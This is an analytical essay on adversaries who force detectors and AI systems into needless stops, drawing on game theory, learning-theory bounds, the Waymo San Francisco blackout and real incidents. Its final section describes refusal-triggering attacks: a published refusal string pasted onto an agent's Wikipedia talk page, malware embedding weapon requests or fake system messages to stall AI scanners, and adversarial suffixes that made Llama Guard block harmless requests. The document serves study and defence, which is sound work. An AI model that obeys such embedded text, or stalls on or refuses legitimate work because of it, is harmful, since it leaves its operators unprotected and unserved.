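*Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) comes closest to addressing whether a detector tuned without attackers still works when they appear. In its model, an attacker sits between a network's users and the detector and can rewrite messages, incurring a penalty that grows with the size of the change. A detector designed without accounting for this attacker catches far fewer abnormal users than it would with no attacker, and none if rewriting carries no penalty. A detector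 designed to account for the attacker performs better, though not as well as with no attacker.

When the detector's threshold was set without accounting for attackers, the attacker leaves normal users' messages alone. In this model, the attacker could rewrite those messages to make innocent people look guilty but would gain nothing from it, so forged alarms never occur.

Another approach is to draw a new threshold at random each period, so that the attacker can't be sure how large a false reading will escape notice. Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021) model this in *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*. The defender doesn't know the attacker's goal, and one possibility is an attacker with nothing to gain, which represents there being no attacker. Again, the attacker gets nothing if detected. A forger with the same control over the sensors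 could trigger the alarm every time by sending a reading above the highest threshold the defender might draw.

Randomness might deter a forger if the company applied it to the response instead. The rival taxi company earns $20 from each stop and pays $5 per forged alarm, so it would lose money and give up if the vehicles obeyed slightly fewer than one alarm in four, chosen at random. The fleet's owner would then pay about $80,000 a month, compared with $100,000 for ignoring every alarm. But the owner would have to know what a stop is worth to its attacker, and the lost money wouldn't deter a government at war. After a crash, it would also be hard to explain to a court that the vehicle had detected the pedestrian but ignored the alarm at random.

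### The price of pessimism

Preparing for the worst attacker can itself have drawbacks. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) trained programs by trial and error to protect a simulated network of 50 computers from ransomware. One defender trained against an attacker who could see everything the defender saw, and the other against an attacker who could see only the computers already captured and their neighbours. Each trained for 3,000 rounds and then played 500 test rounds.

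The defender trained for the worst case did worse on average. It spent 41.85% of its actions on the most expensive option, resetting a computer to its original state, compared with 33.4% for the other defender. It also never chose to do nothing. Galinkin and colleagues conclude that overestimating the attacker leads defenders to overreact to false alarms.

Some of that gap comes from poor learning. The pessimistic defender learned to limit its losses and stopped exploring strategies that could win, and training it for up to 10,000 rounds made it worse. The gap might be smaller with the best possible worst-case strategy. The experiments also varied what the attacker knew but always included an attacker. The paper's theory does allow for an absent attacker, in which case any response is a loss with no benefit.

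That theory has the defender compare the number of alerts with what noise alone would produce. An excess makes the defender more confident that an intruder is present, and it acts once its confidence passes a threshold. The taxi company might rightly conclude from the same kind of excess that somebody is forging alarms, and stop reacting to them. An operator therefore can't follow the advice to "assume the worst" until it has said which attacker would be worse, because fear of hidden intruders leads to stopping too often and fear of forgers leads to stopping too rarely.

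### Rules that change the data they meet

A rule can also fail when people adapt to it for ordinary reasons. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children from homes with many books because such children tend to do well. Books are cheap, so parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with them. The paper models this as a game in which a Jury publishes a rule and a Contestant can change the features the rule uses. The Contestant makes the change when being accepted is worth more than the change costs.

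The school can allow in advance for families who buy books to get in. Suppose a place is worth $1,000 to a family and a book costs $10, so no family will buy more than 100 books to get one. If the school wants homes with more than 150 books, it should ask for 250. Families who already own more than 150 will buy the rest, and it won't be worth the money for the others. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, the method of Hardt and colleagues beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

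Raising the threshold works less well for alarms. The school can raise its threshold because the children it wants will also clear it, if their parents buy the books. But a child in the road doesn't become easier to detect when a taxi company raises its threshold, so the company's cars would ignore real dangers along with forged ones.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) generalized the problem to any prediction that changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is risky charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Each rule θ produces its own distribution of data, D(θ), so the designer should judge the rule by its average loss on that distribution, not on data collected before the rule was used.

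The paper distinguishes a stable rule from an optimal one. A rule is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same rule back. It is optimal if no other rule would have a lower loss once the world has reacted to it. The paper's example is a coin whose bias shifts toward whatever the forecaster predicts. In one version with convenient numbers, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%:

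- Someone who ignores the feedback forecasts 70%, and the coin then lands heads 74% of the time.
- Someone who keeps retraining ends up at 75%. The coin lands heads 75% of the time, so the forecast is stable.
- The optimal forecast is about 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The forecast is less accurate, but it pushes the coin toward being more predictable, and the average squared error is lower.

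Companies commonly deal with changing data by retraining their models. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable rule if the loss function is well behaved and small changes in the rule don't change the data too much. Otherwise it may never converge.

The taxi company can easily end up in that position. Suppose it reviews its policy each month using the previous month's data, and the saboteur forges 200 alarms in any month when the vehicles obey them. In January the vehicles obey, and the company loses $220,000. In February they ignore alarms, so the saboteur stops forging them and the company loses $100,000. In the February data, an alarm has an 8% chance of being real, so in March the vehicles obey again. Each decision is correct for the data it is based on, but the company loses an average of $160,000 a month, when it would have lost $100,000 by ignoring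 the alarms throughout.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the same cycle, in which a model fitted to the initial data is most likely no longer optimal after deployment and retraining only repeats the problem. Later work has found ways to break the cycle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods reaches stability however the data respond. These "no-regret" methods have an average loss that approaches that of the best single rule in hindsight. Switching completely on the basis of last month's figures is not a no-regret method. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) addresses the practical problem that deploying a new model often costs far more than collecting data.

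Stability would at least end the company's monthly reversals, but it wouldn't guarantee low losses. In the coin example, the stable forecast has a higher average error than the optimal one.

### The San Francisco blackout

A policy that worked in ordinary conditions can also fail without any attacker. Waymo's checks with remote staff at dark traffic lights failed this way during the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025.

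They worked for the first few hours of this one too. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that some lights were out by noon but that its cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m. Requests then rose well above normal, answers slowed, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the vehicle could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the number of cars waiting at dark traffic lights. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a vehicle manually.

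The stalled cars also disrupted the city's emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The agency believes its records undercount the incidents because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

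Waymo's safety checks failed because the requests came at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the remote staff can answer 60 requests an hour. At 50 requests an hour, most cars get an answer quickly. At 90, the queue grows by 30 every hour, so a car that asks at the end of the first hour waits 30 minutes, and one that asks at the end of the second waits an hour. Each request is as reasonable as before, but it now leads to a much longer wait. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That may be plenty when cars need help at different times.

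Smith also noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Smith speculated that poor handling of the queue could have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would explain. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software.

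For the invented fleet, the equivalent would be a rise in S. If stops cluster so badly that each one costs $10,000 instead of $1,000, the caution threshold rises from 1% to 9%. An alarm with an 8% chance of being real then no longer justifies a stop, even though nobody has forged anything and the monitor is as accurate as before. A company that set its threshold using the average cost of a stop would have no reason to notice the problem until such a cluster occurred.

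Waymo staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests, and a sudden rise in requests about dark lights now triggers an internal alert. The size of S that evening is harder to judge because, according to the SFCTA, the company declined at a city hearing in March to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

### When the attack-free threshold is still right

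If the data don't respond to the policy, the threshold doesn't need to change. Perdomo and colleagues show that the ordinary, stable and optimal solutions are then the same. An alarm's data don't respond if nobody can forge the alarm, or if everyone who could would lose more by forging it than they would gain from the stop. The stops must also be as independent of one another as they were in the benign data, or the San Francisco problem can still occur.

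The old policy can also remain right despite some forgery. The chance that one of the fleet's alarms was real started at more than eight times the threshold, so the company is right to keep obeying them until there are about 80 forged alarms a month. If an operator's alarms had only a 1.1% chance of being real, a handful of forgeries would make its policy wrong. If real dangers increase along with the forgeries, the policy stays right with more forgeries.

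But the right policy can still be very expensive. Suppose a missed danger cost the fleet $10 million instead of $100,000. The vehicles should obey every alarm until the saboteur was forging about 8,990 a month, or one on nearly nine trips out of ten. The company could keep the same threshold under almost any attack, but the saboteur could cost it almost $9 million a month by spending $45,000 on cardboard.

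## How many times an adversary can make a learning system ask for help

In the example so far, the taxi company's vehicles learn nothing from their needless stops. The thousandth cardboard figure works as well as the first, so only money and opportunity limit the saboteur. If somebody inspected the scene after every stop and told the system whether the danger was real, each trick should eventually stop working, and the saboteur would have to keep finding new ones. Learning theorists have worked out how many times an adversary can succeed before running out of tricks.

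### Never wrong, but free to say "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out a model of learning called KWIK. The learner starts with a list of candidate rules, called hypotheses. An adversary secretly picks one of them as the correct rule and then asks questions, such as whether a particular object is dangerous. The learner must either answer correctly or say "I don't know", in which case it is told the truth. A single wrong answer counts as failure. The question is how many times the adversary can make the learner say "I don't know".

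Li and colleagues were mainly interested in programs that explore unfamiliar surroundings. But if a system stops and asks a person whenever it doesn't know something, their limit on how many times that can happen is also the most stops an attacker can force. The figure is pessimistic because it includes stops for real dangers and assumes an attacker who knows exactly how the learner works.

When the list of rules is finite, a method called enumeration is enough. If all the remaining rules give the same answer, the learner gives that answer. If they disagree, it says "I don't know", is told the correct answer, and crosses out every rule that was wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one rule, so a learner with N rules can say it at most N − 1 times.

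Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one customer starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who these two people are. With 20 regulars there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs, so the owner has to admit ignorance at most 379 times. An owner who only memorized what happened with each group of customers might have to admit it more than a million times.

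Without an adversary, the number of stops could be far lower. If every question split the remaining rules in half, 20 stops would reduce a million rules to one. An adversary looks for questions on which a single rule disagrees with all the others, so that each stop teaches the learner as little as possible. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, point out that if such a question always exists, the true worst case is N − 1 stops.

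When the learner is looking for a cut-off, there is always a sequence of cases that forces it to ask for help every time. Suppose a vehicle has to learn how big an object must be to be worth braking for, and there are a million possible sizes. The attacker shows it the smallest object, then the next smallest, and so on. The vehicle has to stop and ask each time, because each new size could be the first dangerous one. If only the largest size is dangerous, the vehicle makes 999,999 needless stops.

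### One dangerous code

Sayedi and colleagues use another example to show how many stops an adversary can force when mistakes are forbidden. The learner sees codes made of n binary digits, and exactly one of the 2^n possible codes is dangerous. A learner that may never be wrong has to say "I don't know" to every new code until it identifies the dangerous one. The adversary saves that one for last, which forces 2^n − 1 stops, or 1,048,575 for codes of 20 digits.

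A learner that is allowed one mistake can answer "harmless" every time. It will be wrong at most once and never has to stop.

The learner's one mistake under this trade is to carry on at the one real danger. Until then, it behaves exactly like a fleet that ignores every alarm. Whether the trade is worth making depends on the harm cost, H, which the count of mistakes leaves out.

### Trading stops for mistakes

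Most lists of rules allow something between these extremes. Sayedi and colleagues proved that a learner with N rules and m permitted mistakes needs to say "I don't know" at most

(m + 1) × N^(1/(m + 1))

times. Their learner hears the truth after every answer, since it would otherwise not find out that it had been wrong. As Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, notes, this is consistent with the original model, because a learner that is never wrong gains nothing from having its answers confirmed.

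For example, a learner might start with a million possible rules and be allowed one mistake. For each question, it counts how many of the remaining rules give each answer. If fewer than 1,000 rules give the minority answer, it gives the majority answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

Every "I don't know" removes at least 1,000 rules, because whichever side is wrong has at least that many. The system can therefore say it at most 1,000 times before the mistake. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 1,000 rules remain, and the system can sort through them by enumeration with fewer than 1,000 further questions. The total is at most 2,000. Adjusting the cut-off as the list shrinks reduces this to about √(2N), or 1,414.

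The same calculation solves a well-known puzzle. You have two identical eggs and want to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg can fall without breaking. With only one egg, you would be in the same position as a learner that isn't allowed to be wrong, and you would have to start at the first floor and go up one floor at a time, because once the egg breaks you can't test anything else.

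With two eggs, you can risk the first by skipping floors. In a 100-storey building, you could drop it from floor 14, then 27, then 39, making each jump one floor shorter than the last. When it breaks, you use the second egg to test the floors you skipped in the last jump, going up one floor at a time. The later the first egg breaks, the fewer floors are left to test, so you never need more than 14 drops. A learner with N rules and m permitted mistakes is in much the same position as someone with N floors and m + 1 eggs.

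Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, later found a tighter limit, which counts stops and mistakes together. It is the largest t for which

1 + t + t(t − 1)/2 + … ≤ N

where the left-hand side is the number of ways to choose at most m + 1 things out of t. For cut-off rules the limit is exact, so no cleverer method could do better. With a million rules, the two results compare like this:

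| Permitted mistakes | Most stops (Sayedi and colleagues) | Most stops and mistakes combined (Zhang and Chaudhuri) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | about 1,414 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 3 | about 126 | 70 |

Allowing the learner one mistake gives nearly all of the reduction in stops. A learner that always follows the majority never stops and makes at most 19 mistakes, because each mistake at least halves the list.

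### A cap on the total loss

Since these results limit the number of stops, they also limit what the stops can cost. If each stop costs S and each mistake costs at most H, the total loss can't exceed

S × (most stops) + H × m

Each needless stop costs the taxi company $1,000, and each missed danger costs it $100,000. The table below shows the caps, calculated from the figures of Sayedi and colleagues, if the company's vehicles had to choose among a million rules. The last column shows the result if each missed danger costs $10 million instead.

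| Permitted mistakes | Cap if H is $100,000 | Cap if H is $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about $1 billion | about $1 billion |
| 1 | $1.5 million | $11.4 million |
| 2 | $500,000 | $20.3 million |
| 3 | $426,000 | $30.1 million |
| 4 | $479,000 | $40.1 million |

The company should permit three mistakes at the lower harm cost but only one at the higher cost. Permitting the first mistake avoids about 998,600 stops, so forbidding all mistakes makes sense only if a missed danger is roughly a million times as bad as a needless stop.

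Learning therefore limits the exploitable paralysis, however much the adversary spends. At $5 per cardboard figure, the saboteur's leverage ratio stays at 200 until the vehicles have learned the rule, then drops to zero. The company's losses were also capped when it could ignore its alarms, but that cap reset every month, while the cap from learning covers the system's whole life as long as the correct rule stays the same.

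Assigning H to every mistake can make the cap much too high, because a false answer of "danger" also counts as a mistake in these models, although it causes only a needless stop. Suppose a monitor has 100 warning lights, and there is real danger whenever any light in some unknown group is on. There are 2^100 possible groups, so a limit of N − 1 is useless. Sayedi and colleagues note that a learner that is never allowed to be wrong can need exponentially many questions for rules of this kind.

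They also give a method that works far better:

- If a light known to indicate danger is on, answer "danger".
- If only lights known to be harmless are on, answer "harmless".
- Otherwise, count the undecided lights that are on. If there is one, say "I don't know". If there are two or more, answer "danger".

Each "I don't know" settles one light, and each mistake shows that at least two lights are harmless, so there can be at most 100 stops and mistakes altogether. Every mistake is a false "danger". If danger really does depend on the lights in this way, an attacker could force at most 100 needless stops and couldn't make the system miss any danger.

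### When the list of rules is infinite

Enumeration can't work through an infinite list, so Zhang and Chaudhuri defined a measure that applies to any list, the Extended Littlestone's Dimension. It gives the exact number of stops and mistakes an adversary can force when the learner doesn't choose its answers at random. It extends the Littlestone dimension, which gives the number of mistakes an adversary can force when the learner always has to answer.

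For some infinite lists, allowing the learner one more mistake takes the number of times an adversary can make it ask for help from unlimited to zero. Suppose at most three objects are dangerous among infinitely many harmless ones. A learner allowed three mistakes never needs to ask, because it can call everything harmless until told otherwise. But if it is allowed only two, the adversary can keep it asking forever.

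A cut-off on a continuous scale is worse still, because no finite number of permitted mistakes is enough to limit the requests for help. The adversary can always ask about a size between the largest object known to be harmless and the smallest known to be dangerous. Designers can avoid this by rounding. If the vehicle measures objects in a million steps and the cut-off lies on one of them, the limit with three permitted mistakes is again 70 requests.

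### Agents that defer to a mentor

The learners described so far only answer questions, but a vehicle or a software agent also acts, and its actions affect what it encounters next. Several researchers have studied agents that can hand a decision to a mentor, usually a person.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent with a list of possible worlds and a probability for each. It considers the most probable worlds until they cover a set share of the total probability, for example 95%, and picks the plan with the best worst-case result among them. Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor choose its action. It is more likely to defer when the mentor might earn much more reward than its own plan guarantees, and it always defers when its plan guarantees no reward.

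Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's chance of deferring to its mentor on any given step falls to zero over time, and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They also proved that, with enough pessimism, the agent will very probably never cause a kind of event that hasn't happened before, though the mentor might. This result covers disasters that the designers didn't think to describe, as long as recognizing them doesn't take too much computation.

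The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's way of choosing are both on the agent's lists, and that rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The world may depend on everything that has happened so far, so it can include an attacker who reacts to the agent, if that attacker's behaviour is on the list too.

None of this caps the number of stops. Suppose the chance of deferring were 1/t on step t. It would fall toward zero, but the agent would still defer on average about 14 times in the first million steps and 21 times in the first billion, and the total would keep growing without limit. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite limits but knew of none on performance in environments this general. Their agent also needs calculations that are impractical except with very simple lists of worlds.

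In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) limit the number of questions an agent asks a mentor. The agent faces T situations in sequence. In each, it either acts or asks the mentor, and every action carries some chance of irreparable catastrophe.

They first show that, in the worst case, any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. To prove this, they divide the range of situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action. An agent that asks about one section learns nothing about the others, so if it rarely asks, it has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, and together these risks make a catastrophe almost certain.

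The agent can do much better under three assumptions. The mentor's policy must stay fixed, and it must belong to a known class of policies that an agent could learn if catastrophes were impossible. An action the mentor recommends in one situation must also be nearly as safe in a similar one, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. The agent can then follow an ordinary learning method most of the time. It asks for help when the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. As T grows, both the share of steps on which it asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero.

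Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents whose actions permanently change their situation and that have to earn rewards as well as stay safe. They also improved the limit. The number of questions now grows no faster than

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Dividing by T shows that the share of steps with a question falls as T^(−1/(2n + 2)). If we leave out the constant factors, which the theorem doesn't fix, this gives:

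| Dimensions | Questions in a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 32,000 | 100 million |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | about 534,000 | 10^44 |
| 100 | about 934,000 | 10^404 |

These are worst-case growth rates. An agent in friendly surroundings might ask far less, but an attacker tries to bring about the worst case. A million trips would take the taxi company just over eight years. At $1,000 per stop, the cap would be $32 million with one dimension and $534 million with ten, and describing a street scene surely takes more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that giving the agent data to learn from in advance could improve them greatly.

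The limit also grows with the variety of situations, because one of its terms is the greatest distance between any two situations, raised to the power n. An attacker who can show the agent stranger situations than it would otherwise meet might double that distance. In ten dimensions, this would multiply the term by 1,024.

The agent can learn a fairly wide range of policies when the situations it faces are partly random. But if an adversary chooses each situation exactly, the theorem requires the policy class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, so it doesn't cover even a simple cut-off on a continuous scale. The 2024 paper shows that the agent can still handle some of the policies this excludes, but leaves the general question open.

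The method also needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and existing detectors can be poor. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent had learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand over control to a mentor when its situation seemed unfamiliar. More sophisticated detectors did no better than deciding at random at the start of a level whether to hand over. Asking with a fixed probability at every step worked better, probably because an agent still playing after a long time was more likely to have gone wrong.

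### If the mistake is a catastrophe

Accepting some mistakes in exchange for fewer stops only makes sense if the learner survives its mistakes and can learn from them. Fewer stops afterwards don't make up for a first mistake that destroys the vehicle or kills someone. An operator who can't accept any mistake must still allow for 999,999 stops with a million rules, or an unlimited number with many infinite lists of rules.

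Local generalization partly solves this problem. The agents of Plaut and colleagues make mistakes only in situations close to ones the mentor has already dealt with, so each mistake adds little risk. This requires danger to change gradually from one situation to the next, so an attacker can defeat it by finding two situations that look almost identical to the system but differ completely in danger, such as a cardboard figure with nobody behind it and one with a child behind it.

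### Slow and false answers

The KWIK model assumes that a learner who asks for help gets the correct answer before the next question arrives. Suppose instead that the taxi company needs a day to inspect each scene, and the saboteur puts out 20 copies of a new figure on the same morning. All 20 can stop a vehicle before the first report comes back. That makes 20 stops where the model counts one, and the worst case for a million rules rises from 999,999 stops to nearly 20 million.

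Plaut recognizes that people may be slow to respond and suggests that an agent act cautiously until help arrives, perhaps by doing nothing. For a vehicle in traffic, doing nothing means stopping, so a slow answer also raises S, as it did for Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut.

Plaut also describes work with Liaw from 2026 on an agent that has no mentor to ask and learns nothing when it abstains. It explores cautiously, starting with situations close to those it trained on, and its average performance approaches the best possible. But the proof assumes that the situations come independently from a fixed distribution, and an attacker who chooses them would break that assumption.

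Feedback can also vary by chance. Li and colleagues calculated that their method needs 738 observations to estimate the probability that a biased coin lands heads to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. It would need only one if it could observe the probability directly. A company that wants to know how often a certain kind of alarm is real faces the same problem, and each observation requires a stop.

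False feedback is more damaging. Suppose the learner has a single rule, "everything is harmless", but the feedback can contradict that rule on one object. If the learner is allowed no mistakes, it has to ask about every new object forever, because any of them could be the exception. Zhang and Chaudhuri proved more generally that if the feedback can contradict the best rule more times than the learner is allowed mistakes, the adversary can sometimes force an unlimited number of stops.

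Permitting the system more mistakes restores a limit, but the new limit is higher. With a million rules and three permitted mistakes, Zhang and Chaudhuri's upper limit on stops and mistakes rises from 70 to about 1,087 if a single contradiction is possible. An attacker who can mislead or bribe the inspector may therefore gain more from one false report than from many extra cardboard figures.

### An attacker who keeps changing the world

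All these limits on learning from a list assume that the correct rule stays the same. Li and colleagues require the limit on "I don't know" answers to hold even if the correct rule isn't on the learner's list, but then the learner's other answers may be wrong. If an attacker creates a danger that no rule on the list covers, the vehicle may therefore classify the situation as safe, instead of answering "I don't know", and keep driving.

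A saboteur who only wants stops can instead make the vehicles' knowledge out of date. Suppose each new kind of fake forces them to start again with a million rules. If the company permits three mistakes each time, every restart can cost up to $426,000. Ignoring all alarms costs $100,000 a month, so in the worst case learning is cheaper only if the saboteur needs more than about four months to develop each new fake.

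## What it has cost to make AI systems refuse or stall

The taxi fleet and its saboteur are invented. For AI systems that read text, there are some real figures for what an attack cost and some real examples of systems being made to stop, but rarely both for the same case.

### One pasted line

Since the Claude 4 models, a safety classifier can end an answer from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, partway through, with no message explaining why. Anthropic published a test string, a fixed line of characters that triggered this refusal, so developers could check that their software handled it. Frichette's *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains that, as a side effect, anyone who could get that string into the text Claude was reading could stop it.

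The line could arrive in a web form, a document, a log file or a message from another member of a shared chat. Many applications send the whole stored conversation back to the model at every turn, so Claude kept refusing as long as the line stayed in it. Anthropic recommended clearing the conversation after a refusal. Software that didn't do so stayed blocked until somebody found the line and deleted it.

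This happened to an AI agent that ran on Claude at scheduled times. According to clawtom, in *The Refusal String Attack*, someone pasted the string onto the agent's Wikipedia talk page, where editors leave each other messages, with a comment about testing "the claude killswitch". Every run that fetched the page then died. (The agent wrote this account itself.)

The cause took twelve hours to find. The sessions ended without an error message, as they might have after a timeout or a bug. The logs showed usage policy violations, which suggested that the agent was misbehaving, so the first attempted fix was to take away its Wikipedia task. That didn't help, probably because the string was already in the agent's stored text. The operator eventually cleared that text and made the software replace the string before Claude could read it.

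The attacker needed a Wikipedia account and a line that anyone could copy. If pasting it took five minutes and somebody worked on the problem for the full twelve hours, the victims lost 144 minutes to debugging for every minute the attacker spent. The ratio is the same in money if both sides' time is worth the same. It leaves out the work the agent failed to do, because clawtom doesn't say how many runs died or what they were worth.

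After the repair, pasting the line again would not have affected this agent. But the same line worked on other systems built on Claude, and the next attacker did not have to pay for any research.

Some people used the string to keep Claude away from their websites. The blogger Aphyr, tired of AI-written spam, put it on every page of a blog. When Aphyr then asked Claude about one of the pages, the chat paused with a notice that safety filters had flagged it. The string didn't always work, because Claude often read a stored copy instead of the live page and ignored the string in some parts of a page. In *of agents and refusals*, cerement (2026) posted the string on another personal site that February, a couple of days after it "made the rounds".

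These site owners had no particular wish to harm the person asking, so in the attack condition bS + g > k, their b was about zero. Their g was the value of being left alone. S was probably small too, since the person lost an answer and perhaps had to start a new chat. But the owner incurred k only once, and the string could then stop any number of visitors' chats, which nobody seems to have counted.

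Frichette also lists a report of malware that used the string to interfere with AI analysis, where the consequences could be worse. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik considers an automated audit in which a model reads a document and decides which checks to run. If the document contains the string, the model stops before choosing any checks. The operator then misses whatever the checks would have caught, and the record can look like that of an audit that finished normally.

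According to Frichette, Anthropic had fixed the behaviour by May 2026, and the string no longer stops Claude. It had been an unusually good trigger because its effect was predictable. Without it, an attacker has to write text that a safety filter will wrongly flag as dangerous, and the result depends on the filter.

### Malware written to be refused

Malware authors were soon doing this. Many companies now have an AI model check suspicious files before trusting them. In June 2026 the security company JFrog examined a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through packages of shared code. As Cohen (2026) explains in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, the file opened with a passage that was unrelated to the program and looked like a request about weapons, which a model should refuse. The attacker needed the model only to stop before reporting what it had found, not to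 call the file safe.

JFrog gave the file to several models in the ways people normally use them. Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis in every setting. Gemini's blocked it when a program called the model directly, but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen running on a local computer read to the end and identified the malware and the trick. Cohen watched some of the blocked answers being generated, and the models were correctly describing the malicious code when the filter erased the text.

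The cost of such a refusal depends on what the scanner does next. To take invented figures, if the scanner passes the file to a person, the review might cost $30 of that person's time. If it treats "no answer" as "nothing found", the company may install the malware and lose perhaps $30,000. The attacker spends the same amount in both cases, so one setting in the victim's software can multiply the leverage ratio by 1,000.

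Other groups have tried similar tricks. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, reported at the end of August that the security company ESET had found a comment asking for help with a nuclear weapon in a malicious script. A Russia-aligned group had used the script against a target in Ukraine. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* describes a Mac backdoor linked to North Korea. It carried 38 fake system messages about memory errors, expired sessions and other faults, apparently to make an AI tool give up on a session that seemed broken. Both finds show what the attackers intended, but neither report mentions a victim whose scanner stopped.

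The broadest count comes from Talos, Cisco's security research group. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) traced the practice through 84 malware samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The best techniques changed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. This figure covers more than refusals, because some samples contain text meant to make a model classify a file as harmless. If the rate were the same for refusals alone, an attacker would need about three attempts per stop, and each would cost almost nothing.

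Attackers also save set-up work by copying existing text. The first sample of this kind contained a two-line comment assuring AI tools that there was no need to analyse it. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine more scripts from at least four actors.

The text also makes the attack somewhat easier to detect. A model can only react to words it can read, so defenders can search for the same words, and Cohen recommends treating any such passage as a warning sign. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an analysis of a similar sample, which found that conventional detection methods still worked. An attacker facing a scanner that combines a model with conventional detection might be better off leaving the text out.

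### Thirty characters against Llama Guard

Laboratory studies measure success rates and attackers' costs more carefully than the incident reports do. An early study, *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, describes an attack that makes safety filters refuse too much. The main target was Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that labels requests as safe or unsafe before another model answers them. Adding about 30 characters of apparently meaningless English to the end of harmless requests made it block more than 97% of them.

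To find the text, the attacker in this experiment needed the filter's internal parameters, which are public for Llama Guard but not for most commercial models. To use it, the attacker also needed a way into the victim's requests, for instance by changing a template file on the victim's computer. Anyone who can do that has already broken in or tricked the victim into installing something, so k consists mostly of the break-in. The attacker could then do plenty of other damage, but a program whose requests keep getting refused attracts less suspicion than one that crashes.

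Attacks were less effective when the attacker had less access to the system. When the attacker could only send requests to the filter and see its answers, the added text made the filter block 85% of requests if it came at the end and 51% if it came at a random point. Commercial chatbots were more resistant. The same method made GPT-3.5 refuse 53% of requests and GPT-4o at most 16%. Text developed on Llama Guard 3 and tried unchanged on GPT-4o worked 0.7% of the time.

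The best evidence on newer models comes from related attacks. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two older methods that hide a trigger in a document the model consults. On one set of questions, a blunt harmful instruction made Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, refuse 75% of the time and GPT-5.2 refuse 6% of the time. A string of optimized gibberish made Llama refuse 64% of the time and GPT-5.2 22%.

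Newer chatbots seem to ignore crude triggers more often, but that may not be true of separate filters. Zhang and colleagues found that the third version of Llama Guard was easier to trigger than the first. When they inserted their text at a random point in the request, they could block 54% of requests on the first version and 84% on the third. They also tried two existing defences. Both reduced false refusals, but the filter then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones even without an attack.

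### One document per question

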